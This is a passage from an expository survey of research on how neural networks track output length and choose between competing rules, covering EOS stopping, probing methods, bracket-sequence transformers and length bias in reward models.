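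Its hidden states differed from those of the bracket networks. When EOS became the most likely token, the hidden state settled in one cluster and stayed there, even as the sequence continued. Newman and colleagues call this a "length attractor". The LSTM trained without EOS had no such cluster, and its hidden states kept moving between the clusters for different actions. In one 48-action sequence, the EOS-trained network's hidden state reached the attractor only at position 33, well past the training limit, which suggests that the network could handle somewhat longer sequences than those it was trained on before reaching the attractor.

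The damage doesn't affect every LSTM that learns to stop. Raising the limit from 22 to 24 actions adds commands of the form "walk around left thrice", which take exactly 24 actions, to the training data. Blocking EOS then raises the LSTM's score from 0.08 to 0.46, compared with 0.57 without EOS training. The contrast between the LSTM and the transformer is therefore largest on the standard test, where about 80 per cent of the test commands contain such a phrase and none of the training commands do.

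Other recurrent networks may avoid the damage too. In the 2018 study that introduced SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained a small GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with EOS, then blocked EOS on the standard test. The GRU got 60.2 per cent right. GRUs count less efficiently than LSTMs, and Newman and colleagues suggest that this one may have been unable to learn a length attractor, though they didn't test this.

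### The correct length gives away part of the answer

On SCAN, forced continuation can make a network that can't count to three produce the correct output for a "thrice" command. The correct output for "walk around left thrice" is TURN_LEFT WALK, repeated twelve times. A network that keeps alternating these two actions will produce it if the researcher cuts the output after 24 actions. The word "thrice" then affects the answer only through the length the researcher supplies. Newman and colleagues observed that the LSTM without EOS succeeded by repeating its last few actions when a "thrice" command required it.

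The score of 0.61 may overstate how much of the rule the LSTM without EOS had learned. In one example, the correct output was to jump around to the right three times and then run around to the left three times. Each phrase required 24 actions, but knowing the total of 48 isn't enough to determine where the first phrase should end. The network wrote 16 actions for the first phrase, which would be right for "twice", and filled the remaining 32 places with actions for the second.

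The bracket task doesn't have this problem, since knowing the length of a string doesn't help a network choose between a round and a square bracket. Copying a random string is also a stricter test than SCAN, because each additional letter has to match the source, and repeating a pattern won't produce the right letters.

### A change in how the model represents position

The transformers in these SCAN experiments encoded absolute positions, so the position number could influence when they stopped. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, argue that absolute positions are the main cause of the stopping problem in transformers. They trained slightly deeper networks with EOS and let them stop by themselves. With a limit of 33 actions, their network got nothing right with absolute positions and everything right with relative positions, which encode only the distance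 between tokens.

A network probably couldn't score 100 per cent in this way if learning EOS always damaged the rule. But relative positions also affect how the network finds words in the command, so the improvement may not come only from better stopping. On the standard test with a limit of 22, the score rose only from 0.00 to 0.20, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to the combinations of words missing from training. Removing the position number helps with the length of familiar commands, but it doesn't teach the network a phrase it has never seen. It also doesn't solve the length problem in general, since copying models with relative positions still fail beyond their training lengths.

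### Translation shows no consistent gain

Newman and colleagues trained German-to-English translation networks on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and tested them on longer ones. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many words and phrases match a human translation. For the oracle tests, they ended each output at the point that gave the highest BLEU score.

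| Longest training sentence | LSTM, free | LSTM, blocked | LSTM, no EOS | Transformer, free | Transformer, blocked | Transformer, no EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 4.64 | 5.14 | 1.27 | 4.87 | 4.65 |
| 15 | 7.24 | 11.75 | 12.53 | 5.16 | 10.37 | 11.65 |
| 25 | 16.19 | 20.34 | 20.12 | 13.32 | 17.14 | 17.39 |

Blocking EOS helped every time, but training without it helped in only four of the six comparisons, and the largest gain was 1.3 points. The length signal conflicts with the task here too, since the networks translate long sentences better when they can't stop early. But they still translate them badly, so early stopping doesn't cause most of the failure. With a limit of 10 tokens, both designs scored about 25 on sentences of familiar length and below 5 on longer ones, even with EOS blocked.

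Newman and colleagues speculate that ordinary language contains subtler signs of length, which networks can pick up with or without EOS. They had already removed the final punctuation from the training sentences for this reason. Ten-token sentences may also contain too little of the grammar of longer ones, much as the short SCAN commands lacked the phrases with "around" and "thrice".

Removing EOS doesn't completely remove length tracking. On SCAN, the hidden states of both kinds of LSTM varied with position. This is appropriate, because a network following a command such as "turn left twice and walk around right thrice" has to keep track of how many actions it has completed. The count becomes harmful when it makes the network stop at a length that was merely common in training.

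### A large model that stops too early

Blocking EOS has as dramatic an effect in some large language models, called masked diffusion models, as it does in the SCAN transformers. These models start with a fixed number of blank places and fill them in over many steps, in any order, usually beginning where they are most confident. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2025) found that LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this type, gave shorter answers when it had more places to fill. It wrote a working Python function for factorials when it had 128 places, but with 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS tokens.

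The model stops too early because developers padded shorter training responses with repeated EOS tokens, which the model then learned to predict. *VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model this way and measured the probability it assigned to EOS at each position before it had written anything. That probability closely matched the share of training responses that had already ended by that position, so the model had learned the length distribution of its training data.

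This distribution conflicts with the task whenever a user allows much more room than a typical training response needed. EOS is then the most likely token in the last positions, and the model fills those first because it is so confident about them. These EOS tokens make EOS more likely in the positions before them, so EOS spreads leftward and leaves less room for the answer. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model from attending to these tokens on one problem, it still put EOS in the last positions but solved the problem correctly.

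Liu and colleagues also applied forced continuation to LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 512 positions open at once. Banning EOS raised accuracy from 28.43 to 70.66 per cent. The model scored 76.80 per cent when it could stop normally but had to fill the positions in blocks of 64 from left to right, so the ban recovered most of the ability that early stopping had hidden. They graded the first answer in each output because the model often repeated its reasoning and answer once it couldn't stop. Unlike in the SCAN experiments, they didn't have to supply the correct length.

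Changing the training data also works. Kim and colleagues trained two models from the same base, one on responses padded with EOS and the other on responses that ended with a single EOS, followed by a repeating cycle of seven other tokens. With 1,024 places, the model trained with the cycle solved 79.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems and averaged 116 tokens per response, while the model trained with EOS padding solved 40.2 per cent and averaged 11.

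This comparison changes only the extra EOS tokens, and a single EOS at the end of each response did no comparable harm. Most chatbots generate text from left to right and can't use padding that comes after it, so Liu and colleagues don't expect the same failure in them. But the result shows that a model with billions of parameters can contain both a working method for solving problems and a conflicting length pattern, and that it can follow the length pattern instead of the method.

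### How a language model counts characters in a line

Length tracking can also be essential to a task. *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) found that LSTM translation models used something like a counter, which went up as they read a sentence and down as they wrote the translation. This helped them translate because a sentence's length is a good guide to the length of its translation.

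*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Much of the text that language models train on has a fixed line width, so a model has to predict when a new line starts. It receives tokens of varying length and no direct information about how many characters they contain. It therefore has to estimate the number of characters since the last line break, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

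In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 and ends with "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space before it, so the model starts a new line. When the text is about tin instead, the next word fits and the model writes it.

Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation through several stages:

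- Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens to estimate the number of characters in the line. The hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. This keeps neighbouring counts distinct without a separate dimension for each count.
- Other heads compare the count with the line width. They transform the two curves so that a count matches a width slightly larger than itself, and attention to the previous line break rises as the end of the line approaches. Several heads respond at different distances from the end, and together they give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.
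- Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the next word. The two quantities lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The model both encodes this count and uses it. When the researchers removed the six dimensions that carry it, predictions became much worse where a line break came next but hardly changed elsewhere, so the removal did not cause general disruption. When they replaced the hidden-state component for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's decision about the line break changed accordingly.

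The count resembles the length manifolds in the bracket networks, since both are curves or bands of hidden states ordered by position. But Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its count with a limit it infers from the text, whereas a network that learns to stop at 40 letters has a limit fixed by its training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it predicted the breaks with high probability. A length signal can support the rule if the model compares it with the right quantity in the input.

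The count can still go wrong. In files that record changes to computer code, the symbol pair "@@" marks a place where it may make sense to start counting, and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to this pair. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminium example without changing the length of the lines, some attention shifted to the inserted symbols, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. They tested 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the symbols as it would in code, so that a misleading cue disrupted a count that normally helps with the task.

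This is a detailed account of one model on one task. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on publicly available models, found that size alone didn't determine how well a model predicted line breaks.

### Output length in the hidden states of large models

Several studies have looked for information about the length of a whole response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states that models produced while reading a prompt. The probes could predict the response's length before the model had written any of it, and within each model family, they did better on larger models. The same kinds of models did much worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own answers.

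*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used simpler probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in the output of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B had read a GSM8K problem but not yet begun its answer, the probe's estimate of the total length was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for guessing the median length every time. A prediction based only on the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of this improvement, so part of the information comes from the prompt itself.

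Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states in one layer while the model generated text. Depending on the amount and sign, the average response length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the change. This shows that the direction can control length, but not that the model normally uses it to do so. The researchers make this point too, and note that they didn't try random directions for comparison.

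In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models to shorten news sentences and predicted from the hidden states how many tokens the model had written so far. Predictions from the second layer's attention output accounted for up to 99 per cent of the variation in the token count. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, multiplying the ten units that carried the most information about the token count by −10 lengthened one summary from 7 words to 19. For comparison, they also changed the ten units that carried the least information, and the summary stayed exactly the same.

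The same intervention had little effect on output length in models with grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory by having several attention heads share keys and values. Yet the number of tokens written was almost as easy to read from these models' hidden states as from those of the other models. After further training on the summarisation task, changing the units altered the length in these models too.

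The length signal in Moon and colleagues' experiment helped the model do its task, which was to write a summary of a suitable length. Dong, Merzouk and their colleagues did not test inputs where a length estimate would conflict with the correct answer. A model that estimates its answer will take about 200 tokens may just have estimated how much work the problem needs. To test whether such an estimate can override the task, researchers would need problems that resemble training problems with short answers but require much longer ones, and they would have to alter the estimate while the model solves them.

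## Does a model use every property that can be read from its internals?

A probe can read output length from a model's hidden states even if that information has no effect on when the model stops. The model may have encoded the length as a by-product of other computation, or the probe may have computed it from other information in the states.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't need

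In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could recover a property that was useless for a network's task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence had a main verb in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network trained on this set with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

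Much of this information was already in the pretrained word vectors the networks started from. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and almost equal.

In a simpler task, the networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe detected its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about c and did the task just as well, so networks may store irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

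### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

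A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have learned almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

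Many later studies shuffle the real labels instead. How they shuffle them matters when the property is related to length. Suppose a network has copied 300 strings, 100 each of three, four and five letters, and a probe must tell after each letter whether the source has run out. That makes 1,200 hidden states, and the source has run out in 300 of them. The table shows a probe's highest expected accuracy on new strings, in per cent.

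| What the hidden states contain | Real labels | Labels shuffled across all states | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of letters written | 83 | 75 | 83 |
| That number and whether the source has run out | 100 | 75 | 83 |

If the states contain only the position, the probe can still score 83 per cent, because no string ends after one or two letters and every string ends by the fifth. With an ordinary shuffle of the labels, this probe has a selectivity of 8 points, although the states carry no information about the source. If labels are shuffled only between states at the same position, its selectivity falls to zero, while a probe that can read whether the source has run out still has a selectivity of 17 points.

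*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this stricter control. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within each position, so their predictions relied on more than position.

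Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the property from the model's hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random word tags, although other tests suggested it was unusually selective. Hidden states contain the identity of each word, which helps a probe learn any labelling of words. High selectivity is evidence that the model encodes a property, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

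### Nested brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared which properties probes could read with which ones affected the output. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. The most recently opened bracket has to close first, as in Newman and colleagues' bracket task.

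The three probed properties were depth, distance and the last unclosed bracket. Depth is the number of open brackets, and distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting. The last unclosed bracket determines the type of the next closing bracket. After "([{", the depth is three and the last unclosed bracket is "{".

A probe identified the last unclosed bracket every time, but depth and distance were harder to read. In the basic version of the task, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance, and both correlations were lower on longer or more deeply nested strings.

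Sharma and colleagues then removed the probes' directions from the hidden states and measured long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets that had the right type, counting only those at least ten positions after their opening bracket. Removing the depth directions did not change this accuracy in four harder versions of the task. For distance, they removed different numbers of dimensions from a 64-dimensional model and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random directions.

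| Dimensions removed | Loss from distance directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing the directions that best encoded distance affected performance less than removing directions chosen at random. But this result is clear only when few dimensions were removed. With 16 removed, the loss was already large and varied widely between runs.

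Blocking attention had a much greater effect. When a bracket has to close, the second layer puts about 98 per cent of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking this one connection cut long-distance accuracy by an average of 96.7 percentage points in the four harder versions, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection. Blocking the matching connection left accuracy at between 2 and 5 per cent, about what a model would get by guessing among 20 to 40 types, so these models had no other way to find the answer. The random connection is a weak comparison, though, because it carried almost no attention.

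Activation patching gave the same location. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then restored hidden states from the original run at the closing position. Restoring them before the second layer's attention step didn't help, so the bracket's type had not yet reached that position. Restoring them after that step always repaired the answer. Sharma and colleagues note that this was guaranteed, because nothing later in the network brings in information from other positions.

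The researchers repeated the experiment on artificial sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between (as in "the key to the cabinets is"). Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked attention in both layers. This supports the finding about attention, but not the finding about unused information. Subject number was easy to read from the networks' internals, but the task required it. The number of distracting nouns was also readable on familiar sentences, but the researchers don't report removing it to test whether the networks used it.

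### What "unused" can mean

The model may use depth and distance after all. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that determine where attention goes. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many dimensions they removed. They conclude that the attention step probably uses the geometry of depth and distance.

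The two results are compatible if the model needs this information early and not later. The probes read the hidden states of the last layer, where attention has already found the matching bracket, so removing directions from those states can't affect the search. But the researchers don't report removing random directions in the query-and-key test, and doing so in the hidden states had caused a lot of damage, so the drop in attention could be partly due to general disruption.

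If removing directions from the hidden states has little effect, that is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property they encode. The same method had little effect when applied to the type of the last unclosed bracket, which the model certainly needs. This may be because a single direction can't encode which of 20 types the bracket is, so the model could still get the type from other directions.

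Whether a model appears to use depth also depends on which output is measured. Long-distance accuracy depends only on the type of a closing bracket, which depth doesn't directly determine. Depth determines whether the string may end, which requires that no brackets are open, and whether a bracket must close because nesting has reached its limit. A model could use depth for both decisions without any effect on long-distance accuracy. This matters for length patterns because they would mainly affect the decision to end the string.

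Information can also be spread over more directions than a probe finds. In a one-billion-parameter model, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) removed the direction that best predicted position. This reduced the paper's measure of the effect of absolute position by only 3 per cent, whereas switching off 52 random attention heads reduced it by 17 per cent. The directions that a probe weights most may also not be the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. In a test of truthful and deceptive answers, *Decodability is Not Causality* found that altering the features closest to a probe's direction flipped the model's behaviour 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 17.6 per cent for features chosen partly by how active they were.

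### Stack depth when the task requires it

*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) studies tasks in which the answer depends directly on depth. The strings mix several types of bracket, but each type only has to balance with itself, so "([)]" is valid. The model has to predict every symbol that could legally come next. To do this, it only needs to track whether each type has any brackets open, not which bracket opened last.

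Tiwari and colleagues probed one-layer transformers for the depth of each bracket type. Even linear probes had high accuracy, but accuracy on shuffled labels was close to chance. They also built a transformer by hand from a known program for balanced brackets and confirmed that their probes could find depth in it. They explicitly made no claim that the trained models use depth.

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether the model uses depth by removing from its final hidden states the single direction that the depth probe relied on most. The share of strings with every prediction right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

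That measure exaggerates the effect, because one mistake makes the whole string wrong. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of being right at each position and errors were independent, it would get only about 4 per cent of 30-symbol strings entirely right. Accuracy at individual positions also fell, but by less. The comparison with random directions is still good evidence that the effect is specific.

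But Singh altered only the states that feed directly into the output layer and didn't rerun the rest of the network. The experiment therefore shows that the output layer uses this direction, but not that the network used depth in any earlier computation. It also doesn't show that the output layer uses the exact depth. Deciding whether a closing bracket is legal only requires distinguishing a depth of zero from any other depth, and a direction that separates depths will usually do that too.

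Singh's result is compatible with Sharma and colleagues'. In Singh's task, depth determines which symbols are legal, so an output layer that ignored it would fail. In Sharma and colleagues' task, the score depends on which bracket opened last. A probe can read depth in both cases, but together the experiments suggest that whether a model uses depth in its output depends on what the output requires.

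### How to test a length signal

Copying is harder to test than either bracket task, because removing the network's count of the letters written would probably ruin the copy. In ordinary training data, the count also fully determines how close a string is to the usual length, so a probe can't distinguish "40 letters written" from "no training string was longer than this". Newman and colleagues had the same difficulty with the length manifolds in their bracket networks and investigated them by training new networks on different data.

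Different training data could separate the two. Suppose every source string begins with marker A or marker B. Strings with marker A have 31 to 40 letters and strings with marker B have 51 to 60, but the task is always to copy all the letters. The network then practices at every position up to 60, and the usual length differs between the markers even when the count is the same.

A 55-letter string is a conflict input with marker A but an ordinary input with marker B, so the network should copy it in full with B. If it does so but stops near 40 letters with A, the cause can't be an inability to copy the later letters. If it copies all 55 letters with both markers, it doesn't favour this length pattern over the rule.

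For a network that stops early, the next step is to find the signal. One could train a probe to predict the marker from hidden states at the same output position, using labels shuffled within that position as a control. If the probe succeeded, it would show only that the hidden states still contain information about the marker, which could be a by-product like the letter c.

The researcher would then remove the directions that separate A from B and run the rest of the network on the altered states. Doing this at several layers would avoid removing the information only after the network has used it. A newly trained probe could check that the information is gone, and removing the same number of random directions would show how much damage any removal does. The important result would be what the network then writes for the 55-letter string with marker A.

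| Output after the removal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All 55 letters, then EOS | The length signal caused the early stop |
| All 55 letters, then more | The removal also damaged the rule for stopping |
| Wrong letters | The removal damaged copying |
| Still stops near 40 letters | The signal has no effect there, or the removal missed part of it |

The network's output on strings of familiar length should not change. As a check in the opposite direction, the researcher can patch the A signal into the run with marker B just after the 40th letter, which should make the network stop there. A null result would be more informative if the researcher had first tried the method on a network built by hand with a known length limit, much as Tiwari and colleagues did for depth.

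Patching can work at lengths the network never saw in training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tested a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations. The transformer had trained on inputs of length 12 or less, and the test inputs had length 15. Replacing the hidden state at position 12 with one that held a different intermediate result reduced the probability of the original result at the next step from 0.745 to 0.038. In a control, the replacement state came from an input with a different beginning but the same intermediate result, and the probability fell to 0.344. More than half of the drop therefore didn't depend on changing the intermediate result, so a test of length would need a similar control.

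### The closest existing test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have carried out all these steps on a model's decision to stop. Moon and colleagues changed the length of summaries by altering hidden units, but in their study no learned limit conflicted with the task. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studies reward models. These networks score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models.

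Fein and colleagues prepared three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. A model that scores answers only on correctness should score the long correct answer above the wrong one as often as it does the short correct answer. Fein and colleagues found a length direction by subtracting the average hidden state for short correct answers from the average for long ones, then removed it from the final hidden state. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the removal.

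| Reward model | Short correct answer, before → after | Long correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The four newer models were biased against long answers, so their bias conflicted with the intended rule when the correct answer was long. In those cases, removing the length direction made them choose correctly more often, by 8 to 19 points in three of the four. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant. When the correct answer was short, removing the direction barely changed the models' choices.

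DeBERTa, an older model, shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. It favored long answers and couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so it did well only when the correct answer was the long one. Removing the length direction reduced its accuracy to about chance, as one would expect if it had relied entirely on length.

These changes go in the predicted directions and occur mainly where length matters, which is good evidence that length affected the scores. But Fein and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for this test. Their long answers also contained more explanation, so the direction may capture a wordy style as well as length. Like Singh, they altered only the final hidden state, so the experiment doesn't show how the network estimated length.

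A separate check showed that a single direction doesn't always hold all the information about an answer's length. Researchers trained a classifier to tell long answers from short ones, removed the direction it used, and trained another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.509. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the smallest of the newer models, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which means that much of the length information remained.

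## Which rule does a model follow when two fit its training data?

In the reward-model experiment, length only roughly predicted which answer was right. When two rules both label every training example correctly, no example favors one over the other. Li and colleagues built their 270 bracket networks to study this situation.

### Three rules for bracket strings

Each network reads a string of round brackets and labels it true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and the other half satisfy neither.

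A cruder rule checks only the first symbol and answers "true" if it is an opening bracket. It is right for all the true strings, since a properly nested string must start with one, and for half of the false ones, so its accuracy on familiar strings is 75 per cent.

| String | Where it occurs | Equal count | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | True | True | True |
| ((() | Training | False | False | True |
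| ))() | Training | False | False | False |
|)(() | Conflict test | True | False | True |
| )(() | Conflict test | True | False | False |

The string "())(()" has three brackets of each kind, so it passes the equal-count rule. It also passes the first-symbol rule because it starts with an opening bracket. But it fails the nesting rule because its third bracket has nothing to close. At that point the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, drops below zero. The string ")(()" has two brackets of each kind, so it also passes the equal-count rule. Its running difference is −1, 0, 1, 0, and it fails both the nesting rule and the first-symbol rule at the first bracket.

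Li and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 conflict inputs, all with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting. They counted "false" as the correct answer, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the equal-count rule scores zero. A network that bases its answer on the first symbol scores about 55 per cent, because about that share of the test strings start with a closing bracket.

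### Where the networks ended up

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer, and were trained with one of three levels of weight decay, including none. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. This gave 90 networks of each depth.

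| Layers | Scored 0% (pure equal-count) | Answered by first symbol | Scored at least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

None of the one-layer networks learned to check nesting. Two-layer networks showed the strongest tendency to follow the nesting rule, and results for three-layer networks varied enormously. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same strings, and all of them scored above 60 per cent, so the preference for equal counts isn't common to all sequence models.

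Weight decay made networks of the same depth behave more alike. It pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule and two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, often shifted the score on conflict strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. These differences did not show up in accuracy on familiar strings.

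Li and colleagues conclude that following a rule is categorical, meaning that a network adopts one rule or another rather than falling somewhere on a continuum. When they plotted the networks so that those with similar outputs on the conflict strings lay close together, the networks formed a cluster for each of the three rules. The scores support this conclusion well for one-layer networks, but less clearly for deeper ones. About 130 of the 180 deeper networks scored below 90 per cent but above the range that Li and colleagues count as leaning towards equal counts, and only three networks in the whole population rejected every conflict string. Many of these 130 may have learned an imperfect version of the nesting rule, but the scores alone don't separate them into two groups.

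### A shortcut that acts only on unfamiliar strings

The 18 first-symbol networks are odd because the rule they followed on the conflict strings would have mislabelled a quarter of the familiar strings. They must have followed a more accurate rule in training that they did not follow on the conflict strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. A network that hasn't yet learned to count gets most labels right by looking at the first bracket. Once it can count, it learns to suppress this shortcut on familiar strings, but nothing in training forces it to do the same on kinds of strings it never sees.

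Two findings support this. First, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay ended up following the first symbol, compared with none of the 60 trained with it. Weight decay tends to shrink connections no longer needed in training. Second, many one-layer networks that finished with the equal-count rule seem to have followed the first symbol earlier in training. They scored near 55 per cent on the conflict strings when they already labelled familiar strings almost perfectly. Li and colleagues could check individual answers at only five saved points in training, but one-layer networks with scores in this range at those points almost always answered by the first symbol.

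A shortcut can decide a network's answer on new strings without causing any errors in training. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network adds 1 if the first bracket is an opening one, subtracts 1 if it is a closing one, and subtracts 3 if the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ. It answers "true" if the result is above zero. True training strings get +1 and false ones get −2 or −4, so the network labels them all correctly. No training string has equal numbers of both brackets and starts with a closing one. Such a string would get −1, so the network would answer "false" because of the first bracket.

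Nothing in this sum suppresses the first-symbol term, which provides the +1 that gets true strings classified as true. The networks would give the same answers if they still relied on the shortcut, so their answers don't prove that it is a leftover. The effect of weight decay makes a leftover more likely, but Li and colleagues didn't isolate the part of the network responsible.

### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

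If only conflict inputs reveal which rule a network follows, someone without them would need another way to find out. Li and colleagues looked for clues in how the networks process familiar strings.

A network gives its label at an end marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined which positions each attention head attends to from that marker. They call positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones violations, and some heads distinguish these from all other positions. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both kinds of position. False training strings often contain violations, so finding these heads doesn't require conflict strings.

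Most hierarchical heads are one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and to the other positions if it doesn't. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type.

These heads predicted later behaviour well. Of the two-layer and three-layer networks that had one, 96 per cent scored above 50 per cent on the conflict strings. However, about a third of the networks that scored above 50 per cent had no such head.

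Li and colleagues also measured how often a predictor ranked a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. On networks set aside for testing, a predictor using the presence of a hierarchical head scored 85 per cent. One using depth, number of heads and weight decay together scored 95 per cent, because these settings strongly influence which rule a network learns. But when the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the predictor's training data, the score from the settings fell to 54 per cent, while the score from hierarchical heads fell only to 73 per cent.

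### Why removing a "nesting" head can improve nesting

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less, as expected if those heads carry it out, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more.

The string "())(()" illustrates a possible reason. It has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head attends to the five ordinary positions and neglects the third bracket, the only one that shows the string is badly nested. In a properly nested string, every position is ordinary, so the head attends only to ordinary positions there too. Its output may therefore be similar for both strings and push the network towards "true". Spreading attention evenly across all positions includes the third bracket again.

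Li and colleagues have not established the cause, but they conjecture that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that these heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay makes the heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol shortcut.

The result also depends on which strings are used to classify the heads. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to violations on the conflict strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour. Removing heads improved nesting behaviour only if those heads were sign-matching on the conflict strings.

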